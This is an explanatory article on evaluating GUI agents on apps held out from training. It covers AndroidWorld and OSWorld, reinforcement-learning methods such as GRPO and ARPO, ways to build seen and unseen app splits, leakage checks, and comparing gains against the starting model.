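# Evaluating GUI agents on apps held out from training: how seen-versus-unseen splits and checkpoint curves can mislead

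## What GUI agents are trained on and what a held-out app tests

A GUI agent is a model that carries out tasks in software by looking at the screen and clicking, typing or scrolling. The graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, buttons and menus that people use. Computer-use agents work on desktop computers, and mobile agents work on phones. Most current agents are vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and write text. Developers usually train them further on tasks in particular apps. Nobody can train on every app, and *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) puts the number for Android alone at over two million. So developers often keep a few apps out of training, test the agent on those, and take the score as a measure of how well its skills generalise.

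An app is "seen" if the developer used it in the fine-tuning under study (further training of an existing model) and "unseen" if not. The starting model may still have learned from an unseen app in an earlier round of training. For example, *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started from UI-TARS-7B-SFT, whose developers had already trained it on a large collection of annotated GUI sessions. In that paper, an unseen app is one the researchers left out of their own fine-tuning.

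### A text message, step by step

AndroidWorld tests mobile agents on an emulator, a program that imitates a Pixel 6 phone running Android 13. One of its simplest tasks is to send a text message. The task begins as a template with blanks for a phone number and a message, which the software fills at random to create a task instance. It then clears the phone's message database and sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so that every attempt starts from the same state.

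The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, and in some set-ups also a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen. It replies with one action, such as opening Simple SMS Messenger. The emulator carries out each action and returns a new screenshot. The agent might then tap the button for a new conversation, type the number, type the message and tap send. The attempt ends when the agent reports that the task is complete or reaches a step limit, typically twice the number of steps that human annotators needed.

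The checker then searches the message database for a message with the right number and text. The attempt succeeds only if that message is there, regardless of the route the agent took or whether it reported success. Agents' reports can be wrong. *Coati* (2026), a paper on a mobile agent of that name, gives a false-completion rate of 5.4% for its own agent and 14.5% for a competitor, FinalRun. The share of tasks that pass the checker is called the success rate, and nearly every claim about these agents is based on it.

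### Training by imitation and by trial

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. A demonstration is a sequence of screens with the action taken at each one, and training raises the probability that the model produces the recorded action given the same instruction, screen and history. *OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 2,800 instructions and 34,000 action steps across 20 Android apps and went through the data three times. The known weakness of the method is that perfect demonstrations contain no mistakes, so the model never learns to recover from one. To address this, *OpenMobile* had a weaker model start each task and a stronger one take over when a monitor detected that the attempt had gone off course. Training used only the stronger model's steps, but the history still included the earlier errors.

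Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with the model's own attempts and rewards the ones that succeed. The variant that matters most here is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In the version that Gu and colleagues used, the model attempts each task instance eight times, with at most 20 steps per attempt. The checker gives attempt *i* a reward Rᵢ of 1 or 0 at the end and nothing along the way. The algorithm then computes how much better or worse the attempt did than its group:

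Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the eight attempts and σ their standard deviation. Suppose three of the eight succeed. Then μ is 0.375 and σ about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Training makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability far from its old value in one update. The credit is crude, since a pointless tap in a successful attempt gets the same +1.29 as the tap that sent the message. And if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches nothing about the task. That is one reason to begin with easy tasks, as Gu and colleagues did in their longest run.

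Both methods can cause overfitting, where the agent improves on its training material but does no better, or even does worse, on anything else. For example, an agent might learn that the save button is in the top right corner, which is true of the note app it practised on but not of the next one. The standard defence is to split the material into training data, validation data for making choices, and test data, which the developer uses only once, to get the score to publish. One of those choices is which checkpoint to use. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training, and a run of several hundred updates produces many of varying quality. If developers pick one by its score on the test apps, those apps have influenced the agent and are no longer fully held out.

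### Recorded steps and live tasks

A GUI agent can be scored offline or live, and the two scores can differ widely. In offline evaluation, the agent sees screens from recorded human demonstrations and proposes an action for each. Its per-step accuracy is the share of those actions that match what the human did. In live evaluation, the agent operates real software, as in the text-message task, and is scored on the outcome.

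Per-step accuracy is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether an agent completes the task. Rawles and colleagues point out that most tasks have several correct routes, so an agent that opens a menu where the human used a shortcut is marked wrong for a valid action. Per-step accuracy can also make an agent look more successful than it is, which matters more. The demonstrations in OpenMobile average about 12 steps. An agent that chose the right action 95% of the time would finish a 12-step task only 54% of the time (0.95¹²) if any single mistake were fatal. That figure is too pessimistic because real agents can notice a mistake and go back, but an offline test can't show whether they do, since the next screen comes from the recording whatever the agent did. Cheng and colleagues leave static datasets out of their evaluation for this reason, and also because the human annotations in them are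 quite noisy.

Live checkers are also limited because they test only the end state. Two agents with the same score may fail for different reasons, one because it mistypes and the other because it clicks in the wrong place. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) addresses this by scoring more than 2,800 intermediate goals. But live success is still the right measure of whether an agent can do the task in an app it wasn't trained on.

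### AndroidWorld and OSWorld

AndroidWorld consists of 116 task templates across 20 apps. Each template has blanks that are filled with random values, so most templates can yield many instances. Gu and colleagues had to discard 38 of the 116, however, because new random values did not produce distinct tasks. The tasks are spread unevenly across the apps. Simple Calendar Pro has 17, the Android settings app 15, the note app Markor 14 and the recipe app Broccoli 13, while Simple Draw Pro has one. Some tasks use more than one app, such as writing a note in Markor and sending its contents by text message.

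OSWorld is the main desktop counterpart. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page describes 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications, each with a configuration for the starting state and a script that checks the result. Eight of them depend on Google Drive and often break, so researchers may drop them and report on 361. In July 2025 the lab repaired faulty tasks and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. OSWorld's task descriptions have no blanks to fill with new values. Rawles and colleagues count one instance per task, which makes it harder to produce fresh tasks for training.

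Scores on both AndroidWorld and OSWorld have risen very fast. In 2024 the best agent completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 80% for humans, and the best model completed 12.24% of OSWorld tasks, compared with about 72% for humans. The human figure for AndroidWorld comes from two software engineers who had one attempt at each task, so it is not an upper limit. By August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the highest verified score for a single model working only through the screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a system that can also write code, had reached 90.2%.

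On AndroidWorld, *Coati* reports an average of 86.5% over three trials. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% for its specialised phone model and 80.2% for Google's general model Gemini 3.1. FinalRun's developers published a higher score of 97.4%, but the system completed 83 of the 116 tasks (71.6%) when *AndroidFlux* (2026) re-ran it, and scored 59.9% in *Coati*'s comparison. Such runs can differ in the underlying model, the software around it and the agent's access to the phone. A gap of a few points between two papers therefore means very little, and comparisons are more useful when one team runs every system under the same conditions.

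High scores on these tasks don't mean that agents have mastered computer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) criticises the original desktop tasks as short and narrow, and replaces them with 108 long workflows that take a skilled human a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. On these workflows, the score tracker Steel lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% when partly finished tasks earn partial credit and at 41.7% when only complete ones count. Anthropic ran this test itself, with modified tasks and grading.

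AndroidWorld and OSWorld were created as tests and came without training sets. That was harmless while researchers mostly compared off-the-shelf models. It became a problem once they wanted to do reinforcement learning, which needs live software and a reliable checker, because the benchmarks were the obvious place to find both. Gu and colleagues observe that some researchers trained and tested on the same tasks, citing Papoudakis and colleagues (2025), and that others wrote synthetic training tasks without verifying that none of them matched the test. After that kind of training, an agent with a high score may really complete the test tasks, but the score is no evidence about whether it generalises.

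Keeping the test instructions out of training helps, but it doesn't make the apps unseen. Cheng and colleagues used none of AndroidWorld's test instructions and analysed how far their own instructions overlapped with the test set. But they collected their demonstrations in AndroidWorld's emulator, so their better model's score of 64.7% there measures how well it handles new instructions in a familiar environment. Testing how well a model handles new apps requires splitting the apps themselves between training and testing, as Gu and colleagues did when they turned AndroidWorld into a benchmark with separate training and test sets.

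### What a held-out score estimates

Reinforcement learning theory formalizes this idea as a *contextual* Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the available actions, the rule by which actions change the state, and the reward. On a phone, the state is the current screenshot plus the history of the attempt. The operating system and the app determine how actions change the state, and the reward is 1 or 0 at the end. The contextual version adds a context, c, drawn from a probability distribution P before each attempt and fixed until the attempt ends. The context can be a task instance, a template or a whole app. If it is a calendar app, the agent sees calendar screens, and its actions create events and set reminders.

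Zero-shot policy transfer is a way of evaluating an agent in such a setting. (The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and "zero-shot" means without any training on the test contexts.) The researcher takes two sets of contexts from the same distribution P, with no member in common:

C_train ∩ C_test = ∅

The agent trains on C_train only. The quantity of interest is its expected final reward on the others:

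E[ r_T | c ], averaged over c in C_test

Since the final reward r_T is 1 or 0, its expected value is the probability of success, averaged over the test contexts. When the contexts are apps, this is the average success rate on apps not used in fine-tuning.

A researcher can check that the two sets don't overlap, but it is much harder to justify the assumption that both come from the same distribution, because the apps in AndroidWorld were not chosen at random. Rawles and colleagues picked them for common uses, popularity and convenience. The apps had to work without a login and store their data on the device, and those that don't ship with Android had to be open source so that everyone could install the same version. These criteria are sensible for a reproducible test, but they mean that P, in practice, is something like "apps that suit a benchmark", and the formula gives no guarantee about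 software outside that group.

The most modest conclusion a reader can draw is that the agent will succeed at about the measured rate on fresh tasks of the same kinds in these test apps. Supporting even that conclusion takes more than one run. When Rawles and colleagues ran one agent with three different random fillings of the blanks, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%.

A more useful conclusion would be that the agent will do about as well on other apps like these. The test apps then serve as a sample of a larger population, so their number and variety matter. A hundred tasks in one note app provide a lot of evidence about that app but little about note apps in general. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high score may show only that the agent knows the app. The conclusion also depends on what "like these" means. For AndroidWorld, it would have to mean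 apps that need no login and store their data locally, which excludes most banking, shopping and social media apps.

People usually want to hear that an agent can work in any app. A small set of test apps can't establish this by itself, and the existing evidence calls for caution. *HyMobileAgent* scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but completed only 42.0% of the tasks on HyMobileWorld, a test on physical phones in Chinese-language settings. The HyMobileWorld tasks may be harder, so the 40-point gap should not be attributed entirely to unfamiliar apps. Still, anyone who took the AndroidWorld score as a forecast for phones in general would have expected about twice the success rate the agent achieved on HyMobileWorld.

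## Deciding what counts as unseen and building the split

Developers can hold out data at five levels, and "unseen" means something different at each. If they hold out task instances, the agent meets familiar tasks with new details, such as the same contact form with another name. If they hold out templates, it meets new tasks in a familiar app. If they hold out apps, the screens are new as well, though the agent may have practised in another app of the same kind. If they hold out a whole category, such as calendars, the agent hasn't practised in any app of that kind. If they hold out a platform, for example by training on Android and testing on iOS, the conventions that apps share change too. Success at an easier level is weak evidence of success at a harder one. An agent that has learned one route through one app can handle any number of new instances of the same task, and Tran and colleagues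 raise this concern about high scores.

### The first held-out splits

*Mind2Web* (2023), a dataset of recorded human sessions on websites, already separated three levels of unseen test data. Its training set has 1,009 tasks from 73 websites. The cross-task test has 252 other tasks on the training websites, and the model has probably trained on similar ones. The cross-website test has 177 tasks on websites absent from training, though the training set includes other websites in the same field. The cross-domain test has 912 tasks on 73 websites from two fields, Information and Service, that are entirely absent from training.

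*AdaptAgent* (2024) compared the cross-task test with the training tasks by word overlap and found near-copies across the split. It used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. "Book a flight to Oslo" and "book a flight to Rome" share four of six words and score 0.67. The researchers then pooled the training and test tasks and, for each website, moved the tasks least like any other into a new test set. This removes the near-copies but also fills the test with the most unusual tasks, which may be harder.

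*Android in the Wild* (2023) extended held-out splits to phones. For new Android versions, it trains on recordings from Android 10, 11 and 12 and tests on Android 13. For new instructions, it masks the verb or the object of each instruction and groups instructions by the remaining words, so that "open the shopping cart" and "view the shopping cart" stay in the same split. For new apps and websites, it randomly assigns each one, with all its recordings, to training (80%), validation (10%) or test (10%). Keeping each app's recordings together is essential because splitting them at random would put every popular app in both training and test. For much of the data, though, the paper infers the website from the wording of the instruction, so a task labeled with a held-out website can still start on a familiar page, as when an agent has to search for newegg.com on Google.

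### AndroidControl and the cost of new apps

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) examines how much an agent improves in apps it hasn't trained on when it is given more demonstrations. Over a year, 20 annotators recorded 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps they chose themselves. The resulting dataset, AndroidControl, has 13,604 training demonstrations from 769 apps and an app-unseen test of 631 demonstrations from the other 64. It also has tests for unseen tasks (803 demonstrations) and unseen categories (700), and an in-domain test (721) from the same distribution as the training data.

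The tests overlap heavily. Their sizes add up to 2,855, but only 1,542 demonstrations remain after subtracting the training and validation data from the total. If the in-domain test shares none of its 721 demonstrations with the others, the three out-of-domain tests contain only about 820 distinct demonstrations, although their sizes add up to 2,134. The counts also conflict with the description, which says every category-unseen demonstration is also in the app-unseen test, because the category-unseen test has 700 demonstrations and the app-unseen test has only 631. Because the three out-of-domain tests share so many demonstrations, similar scores on them are close to one result reported three times, and they can't show whether a new category is harder than a new app.

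Screens in the unseen apps are also simpler, averaging 185 elements against about 222 in the training and in-domain data. Li and colleagues trace this to a few apps with very many elements. Without the top 5% of apps, the average for the whole dataset falls to 181, and the small sample of test apps happened to include few of these outliers. Fewer elements mean fewer wrong things to tap, so the difference probably raises scores on the unseen apps.

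For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a Google language model, which read each screen as text. They gave it either the goal alone ("add an alarm for Saturday at 6am") or the goal with a description of the next step ("set the hours to 6"). The scores are per-step accuracy on recordings, in percent:

| Training demonstrations | Goal only, in-domain | Goal only, unseen apps | Next step given, in-domain | Next step given, unseen apps |
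|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 81.9 | 76.3 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 78.5 |

When the agent was given only the goal, going from 1,000 to 10,000 demonstrations added 12.0 points in-domain and 6.6 in unseen apps. The gap grew from 1.2 points to 12.3. When the agent was also given the next step, the final gap was only 4.7 points. So finding a described button seems to transfer fairly well to unfamiliar apps, and better than working out which steps they require. With 100 demonstrations and the next step given, the agent did 4.1 points better in unseen apps than in-domain, which is odd but fits the simpler screens.

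Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. An agent that can't recover from mistakes needs about 99% accuracy per step to complete 95% of five-step tasks (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). By extending the trend lines, Li and colleagues estimated that this would take 2 million demonstrations in-domain and 150 million out of domain. The larger figure is a projection to 11,000 times the data they had, based on a single model that is now several generations old, so it would be unwise to plan a budget around it. The measured scores do show that accuracy grew more slowly out of domain.

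### Holding out categories and platforms

In *TransBench*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested new apps separately from new categories, but only for clicking. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and its click counts as correct if it lands inside the right element. They fine-tuned the model Aria-UI on 18 apps from seven categories, then tested it on 35 other apps from those categories and 28 apps from different ones. Accuracy rose in both groups, but only slightly more in the familiar categories. An unfamiliar category may matter more for whole tasks, because an agent trained on one calendar app can carry over steps such as setting a start time and a reminder to another.

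The platform results concern familiar apps on an unfamiliar platform. Lu and colleagues divided these data by platform and not by app, so the iOS test included the same shopping and banking apps that were in the Android training data. Training on 5,000 examples from old Android versions raised accuracy on iOS from 77.6% to 82.6%, slightly more than training on iOS itself did (82.0%). Training on web pages raised accuracy on Android from 81.4% to 84.9% but left accuracy on the web at about 66.5%. Part of any such gain probably comes from learning the task format.

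### How Gu and colleagues split AndroidWorld

AndroidControl consists of recordings, so Gu and colleagues built AndroidWorld-Generalization from AndroidWorld to get similar levels in live apps. They filled in each template's blanks using different random seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. They discarded the 38 templates that don't vary, which left 78 templates and none for three of the apps.

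The unseen-instance test used three seeds that were not among the 16 used for training. Sixteen seeds and 78 templates give 1,248 training tasks, but different seeds sometimes produce the same task, and removing duplicates by hand left 1,149. The unseen-template test also excluded apps with only one template and split the remaining templates within each app about 3:1. Whenever a medium or hard template went into the test, at least one template of equal or lower difficulty from the same app stayed in training.

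For unseen apps, they again aimed for a 3:1 split but moved whole apps. They picked a combination that gave both sides about the same shares of easy, medium and hard templates. The five test apps are Audio Recorder, Clock, the map app OsmAnd, the to-do app Tasks and the recipe app Broccoli, which supplies half of the test templates.

| New in the test | Training instances | Test instances | Templates (training / test) | Apps (training / test) | Mean difficulty, 1–3 (training / test) |
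|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,149 | 234 | the same 78 | the same 17 | 1.68 / 1.68 |
| Templates | 836 | 54 | 57 / 18 | the same 14 | 1.70 / 1.72 |
| Apps | 905 | 48 | 62 / 16 | 12 / 5 | 1.68 / 1.69 |

Apps vary so much in size that the ratio came out at nearly 4:1 for templates and 2.4:1 for apps. This does little harm, but the difficulty labels are a bigger limitation because they reflect how many steps and how much reasoning a task takes, not how confusing the app is. Two sets with the same average difficulty label can still differ in how hard a given model finds them.

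Dropping the 38 fixed templates also removed more tasks than necessary. It makes sense for the unseen-instance test, where a fixed task would appear in both training and test. But a fixed task in a held-out app can't have appeared in training, and keeping such tasks could have kept some of the three lost apps in the test, which would have helped because there were so few apps to begin with.

### Ways an unseen app can be familiar

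When a held-out app isn't new to the agent, the most common reason is that the starting model was already trained on it. Gu and colleagues don't report whether any of their five test apps were in the training data of UI-TARS, their starting model. If OsmAnd was in that data, their experiment still tests whether reinforcement learning on other apps helps in OsmAnd, but the final OsmAnd score doesn't show how well an agent does in an app it has never seen.

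Where the earlier data are public, a developer can compare package names, the identifiers under which Android installs apps, and then compare screens. *GUI-JEPA* (2026), a paper on a fast phone agent, compared its AndroidControl test screens with its 189,262 pretraining screenshots, most of them from GUI-Odyssey, a dataset of phone tasks that span several apps. It reduced each screenshot to a 64-bit perceptual hash, a code that changes little when the picture changes little, and looked for test screens within eight bits of a pretraining screen, where two random screens typically differ in 32. After a second comparison of the images themselves, 58 of the 9,987 test screens (0.58%) had a near-duplicate, all of them generic system screens. Removing the 43 affected demonstrations lowered the score by 0.2 points.

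*GUI-JEPA* concludes that leakage is negligible, which is true of copied screens but not of apps. 26% of the test demonstrations use an app that also appears in GUI-Odyssey, and anyone who wanted to call the test apps unseen would have to discard them.

Holding out a dataset doesn't hold out its apps. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on AndroidControl and AITZ, and treats GUI-Odyssey as out of distribution. No GUI-Odyssey recordings were used for training or tuning, but AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey have apps in common, so some of the test probably still took place in apps from the training data.

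An app can also be unseen in one stage of fine-tuning and seen in the next. In *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a language model on AndroidControl's demonstrations, which leave out almost all of AndroidWorld's apps. The model then completed 22.1% of an 80-task subset of AndroidWorld, which is nearly an unseen-app score. Most of its successes were easy tasks close to its training, such as switching Bluetooth on or off. They next trained the model by reinforcement learning in AndroidWorld itself, with a memory that replayed successful steps from each task, and the success rate rose to 51.3%. They use this figure to compare learning algorithms, which is fair because the rival algorithms also trained in AndroidWorld, but it does not measure success in unseen apps. A developer can avoid this confusion by making a table with a row for each app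 and a column for each stage of training, and calling an app unseen only if no stage of the fine-tuning used it.

Synthetic training tasks need to be checked for overlap with the test set. Cheng and colleagues generated theirs in AndroidWorld's own emulator, then compared the synthetic and test instructions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Only 3.5% of the synthetic instructions had a similarity above 0.7 to the test set, which the team interprets as moderate relevance rather than duplication.

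The overlap looks larger when measured from the test tasks. The same paper lists the nearest synthetic instruction for each of the 116 test tasks, and for 42 of them (36%) the similarity is above 0.7. One test task is to create a playlist called "Acoustic Sessions 86" with the songs City of Stars and Echoes of Silence. The nearest training instruction is to create a playlist called "Acoustic Sessions" with City of Stars and Distant Memories. The resemblance presumably comes from content already in the emulator.

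Cheng and colleagues also retrained their model without the instructions most similar to the test. Removing the closest 10% made only a marginal difference, but removing the closest 40% lowered performance notably more than removing a random 40%. They attribute this to the larger cut removing core functions of the apps, which the model then never learns. This is a reasonable defence against the claim that the model memorised the test. It also confirms how much the score depends on having practised these apps' functions, which an agent cannot have done in an unseen app. Developers who check for overlap should therefore find the nearest training task for each test task and report how many test tasks have a close match.

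Sister apps are harder to catch because they have different names but very similar interfaces. AndroidWorld includes Simple Calendar Pro, Simple Gallery Pro, Simple Draw Pro and Simple SMS Messenger, and an agent trained on the calendar would find much of the gallery familiar. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews how test data leak into training and identifies samples with a common source on both sides of a split as one of the most prevalent routes. Apps from one family fit that description. None of Gu and colleagues' five test apps belongs to the Simple family, so their split doesn't divide that family, though Clock probably resembles other apps that ship with Android.

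Screenshot hashes also help here if there is a baseline match rate for comparison. In *GUI-JEPA*, the eight-bit threshold alone matched 35.0% of test screens to other demonstrations from AndroidControl and 9.5% to the pretraining data. A test app whose screens match those of the training apps at the higher rate may not be unseen.

Some tasks use apps from both sides of the split. AndroidWorld has tasks that copy recipes into Broccoli from a note in Markor or a picture in Simple Gallery Pro. In AndroidWorld-Generalization, Broccoli is a test app and Markor a training app, so an agent would do part of the Markor task in an app it had trained on. It is worse if a training task opens a test app, even briefly, because the agent has then practised in that app. Gu and colleagues give no rule for tasks that mix training and test apps. An evaluator can find them by running every task once, logging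 the package name of each app that comes to the front, and comparing the log with the split.

Most of these checks require the training data, and Cheng and colleagues point out that this data is closed for the leading mobile agents. Researchers can probe the finished model instead, for instance by testing whether it predicts a passage suspiciously well. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such probes noisy and contested. They also target text, and practice in an app may leave no text to probe for, so a clean result doesn't prove that the model never saw the app.

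The survey's preferred remedy is to build tests after the model's training cutoff. For a GUI agent, that could mean using an app released after that date or one the researchers write themselves. The model can't have seen that app in training, but it may have seen similar ones, since a new to-do app will look much like older ones. With a closed starting model and existing apps, developers can state which apps they used for fine-tuning but can't establish what the model had seen before that.

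### Dividing a pool of apps

Most of these problems are easier to avoid than to repair, provided the developer divides the apps before anyone writes a training task. For a pool like AndroidWorld's, the work could go in this order:

1. Decide what the test should show. If the claim is about new apps of familiar kinds, each category needs apps on both sides. If it is about new kinds of app, move whole categories to the test side.
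2. Run every template once. Record the apps it opens, the number of steps, the difficulty label and whether different seeds produce different tasks.
3. Put sister apps, and different versions of one app, into groups that stay together. Don't group apps merely because a task uses both, or one popular note app could tie half the pool together.
4. Look for every app in the starting model's published training data and put the ones that appear there on the training side. If the data are secret, record the exposure as unknown.
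5. Draw the test apps by lot, within limits. There are 6,188 ways to choose five apps from 17, few enough for a computer to list them all, discard those that split a group or leave the difficulty unbalanced, and pick one of the rest at random. This leaves less room for wishful choices than picking by hand.
6. Draw the validation apps, which are for choices such as the checkpoint, from the remainder in the same way. AndroidWorld-Generalization has none, so its users would have to give up some of the 12 training apps. Taking three would leave nine.
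7. Assign a multi-app task to training, validation or test only if all its apps are on that side. Discard the mixed tasks or report them separately.
8. Uninstall or disable the validation and test apps in every emulator where the agent trains or where another model explores and writes synthetic tasks.
9. Generate the instances and delete duplicates. Then list the nearest training task for each test task and the nearest training screens for each test app, and publish both lists with the app versions and seeds.

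## Comparing seen and unseen scores with the starting model's

Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks in the apps it trained on and 45% of those in the test apps. The 15-point gap may arise because the test apps are unfamiliar or because they are harder. If the starting model scored 50% and 35%, training raised both scores by 10 points, and the gap existed before training. If it scored 45% on both, training raised the score on the seen apps by 15 points and left the score on the unseen apps unchanged. The final scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether training helped on the unseen apps unless they are compared with the starting model's.

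Difficulty labels like the ones Gu and colleagues balanced can't settle this, because difficulty depends on who is doing the task. In XLANG Lab's tests on OSWorld, people completed between 70.5% and 75.0% of the tasks in every category. GPT-4, reading each screen as a text list of elements, completed 26.5% of the tasks in VS Code and the image editor GIMP, but only 3.6% of the office tasks and 3.0% of those that span several apps. A split with VS Code and GIMP on one side and office software on the other would look balanced by human scores, but GPT-4 would have a gap of more than 20 points before any training.

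One solution is to give the agent the same task in different apps. With an ordinary split, the best baseline is the starting model, the same agent without the fine-tuning.

### The change-from-start comparison

Let S₀ and U₀ be the starting model's success rates on the seen and unseen sets, and S₁ and U₁ the rates after fine-tuning. The comparison is the gain on seen minus the gain on unseen:

D = (S₁ − S₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

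D also equals the final gap minus the initial gap, so a fixed difference in difficulty cancels out. In the example above, D is 0 in the first case and 15 in the second. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and use it to estimate a policy's effect in the places that adopted it.

The unseen gain, U₁ − U₀, shows whether anything transferred. D shows how much more the agent gained on the apps it trained on. A method that teaches nothing also has a D of zero, so a paper should report all four scores. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers. Its "relative robustness" is the change a method makes to accuracy on the unfamiliar test set. Its "effective robustness" is how far that accuracy exceeds the level expected from the model's accuracy on the familiar set. A method can have high effective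 robustness without being useful, so the paper uses both measures.

Reading D as the effect of practice requires an assumption that economists call parallel trends. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), the usual form of this assumption is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy being studied. For a GUI agent, it means general improvements, such as more accurate clicking, would raise scores on both sets equally, but we can't tell from four scores whether that is true.

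The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure gains. A rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both five points, but the first doubles the number of successes and the second increases it by a tenth. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that unless the groups were assigned almost at random, the parallel trends assumption holds on every scale only under quite restrictive conditions. This is another reason to choose the test apps at random, although a random sample of five apps can easily be unbalanced.

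The main alternative to percentage points is the odds of success, p/(1 − p), usually expressed as logarithms. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives some support for using log-odds, because across many image datasets, accuracy on unfamiliar images plotted against accuracy on familiar ones follows a straight line when both are converted to log-odds. GUI agents may not follow the same pattern, but both versions of the comparison are quick to calculate, and a conclusion that holds in only one of them is weak.

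Floor and ceiling effects are the extreme cases. An agent that starts at 90% on the seen apps can gain at most 10 points there, however much it learns, and an agent that starts at 0% on the unseen apps can't score any lower. Researchers sometimes create a floor effect by accident. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld tasks from Chrome and from LibreOffice's presentation and spreadsheet apps. They trained on the 75 tasks that the starting model could solve in 32 attempts, and called the other 65 held-out.

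The choice makes sense for training, because an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task it always fails. But it means the held-out tasks are mostly ones the starting model could not do. The score on them can hardly fall, so it would barely reflect any damage to the agent's existing skills. The main result, a rise from 22.6% to 34.5% averaged over three runs, combines all 140 tasks, training and held-out. Shang and colleagues report the two groups separately in an appendix, but the held-out tasks come from the same three apps as the training tasks.

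Task selection can also produce an apparent gain without any training. If a developer picks tasks because the starting model failed them once, the model will pass some of them on the next attempt. The developer should therefore measure the starting score in a fresh run after choosing the tasks, using the same step limit and checker as in the final run.

### ARPO in counts

*ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reinforcement learning generalises on the desktop. Its method adds a store of past successes to GRPO. When all eight attempts at a training task fail, it replaces one with an earlier success on the same task, so the group still provides a training signal. The researchers gave UI-TARS-1.5-7B 16 attempts at every OSWorld task and kept the 128 it solved at least once. They trained on 32 of these and tested on both those 32 and the other 96. This selection meant that neither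 group's score was stuck at zero.

The paper reports percentages, which convert exactly into whole tasks:

| | Starting model | After GRPO | After ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 trained tasks | 14 (43.8%) | 22 (68.8%) | 26 (81.3%) |
| 96 other tasks | 53 (55.2%) | 50 (52.1%) | 54 (56.3%) |
| Raw gap, in points | −11.5 | +16.7 | +25.0 |
| Difference in gains (D) | – | 28.1 | 36.5 |

The starting model already succeeded more often on the untrained tasks, so the raw gap after training understates the difference in improvement by 11.5 points for both methods. With ARPO, the agent gained 12 successes on the 32 trained tasks and one on the 96 untrained tasks. The improvement is also uneven when measured in odds of success, which rose more than fivefold on the trained tasks and by 4% on the untrained ones. A ceiling effect can't explain the difference, because the starting model failed 43 of the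 96 untrained tasks, which left plenty of room to improve.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues write that ARPO "recovers generalization capability" after plain GRPO had slightly underperformed the starting model. Out of 96 tasks, GRPO solved three fewer than the starting model, and ARPO solved one more than the starting model, or four more than GRPO. The result on a single task can easily change from one attempt to the next. On one task that the paper follows, turning the 2 in H2O into a subscript, the agent succeeded 25% of the time before ARPO and 62.5% after, so even the improved agent fails three attempts in eight. Differences of three or four tasks are therefore too small to show that GRPO did harm or that ARPO's memory protects against overfitting.

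The paper's introduction says that RL training "hardly benefits out-of-domain agentic tasks", but the list of contributions just below it reports "moderate generalization improvements". The counts support the first description. Training on only 32 tasks may partly explain the limited generalization, and the researchers call for more diverse tasks and more computing power.

The label "out-of-domain" also overstates how different the 96 tasks are from the training tasks, because the split holds out tasks, not apps. OSWorld's tasks draw on eight main applications and a few system tools, so many of the 96 probably take place in apps where the agent had practised. The 56.3% is therefore not a score on unseen apps. If anything, the overlap makes the result more discouraging, because the agent gained almost nothing even on new tasks in apps it had probably practised in.

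A second set of ARPO figures shows why the starting score has to come from the same evaluation as the final one. In the table above, the starting model succeeds on 67 of the 128 tasks, or 52.3%. Lu's *ARPO_UITARS1.5_7B*, the download page for a model trained on all 128 tasks, reports 88 successes, or 68.7%, for the same starting model.

The two evaluations probably used different rules. Some evaluations replace the agent's last action with "fail" when it runs out of steps, which earns credit on OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks, where declaring failure is the right answer. Lu, Zhong and colleagues also used a stricter rule that forbids this replacement. On the whole benchmark, the starting model scored 23.5% (about 87 tasks) under the usual rule and 18.2% (about 67 tasks) under the strict one. The strict score matches the table. Comparing a starting score from one evaluation with a final score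 from the other would introduce an error of up to 16 points.

The download page also shows how a score for the whole benchmark can mislead. ARPO raised the success rate on all 369 tasks from 23.5% to 29.9%, which is about 24 more successes. About 20 of those came from the 128 trained tasks, where the rate rose from 68.7% to 83.9%. Only about four came from the other 241 tasks, which the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts.

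### ComputerSD and the combined score

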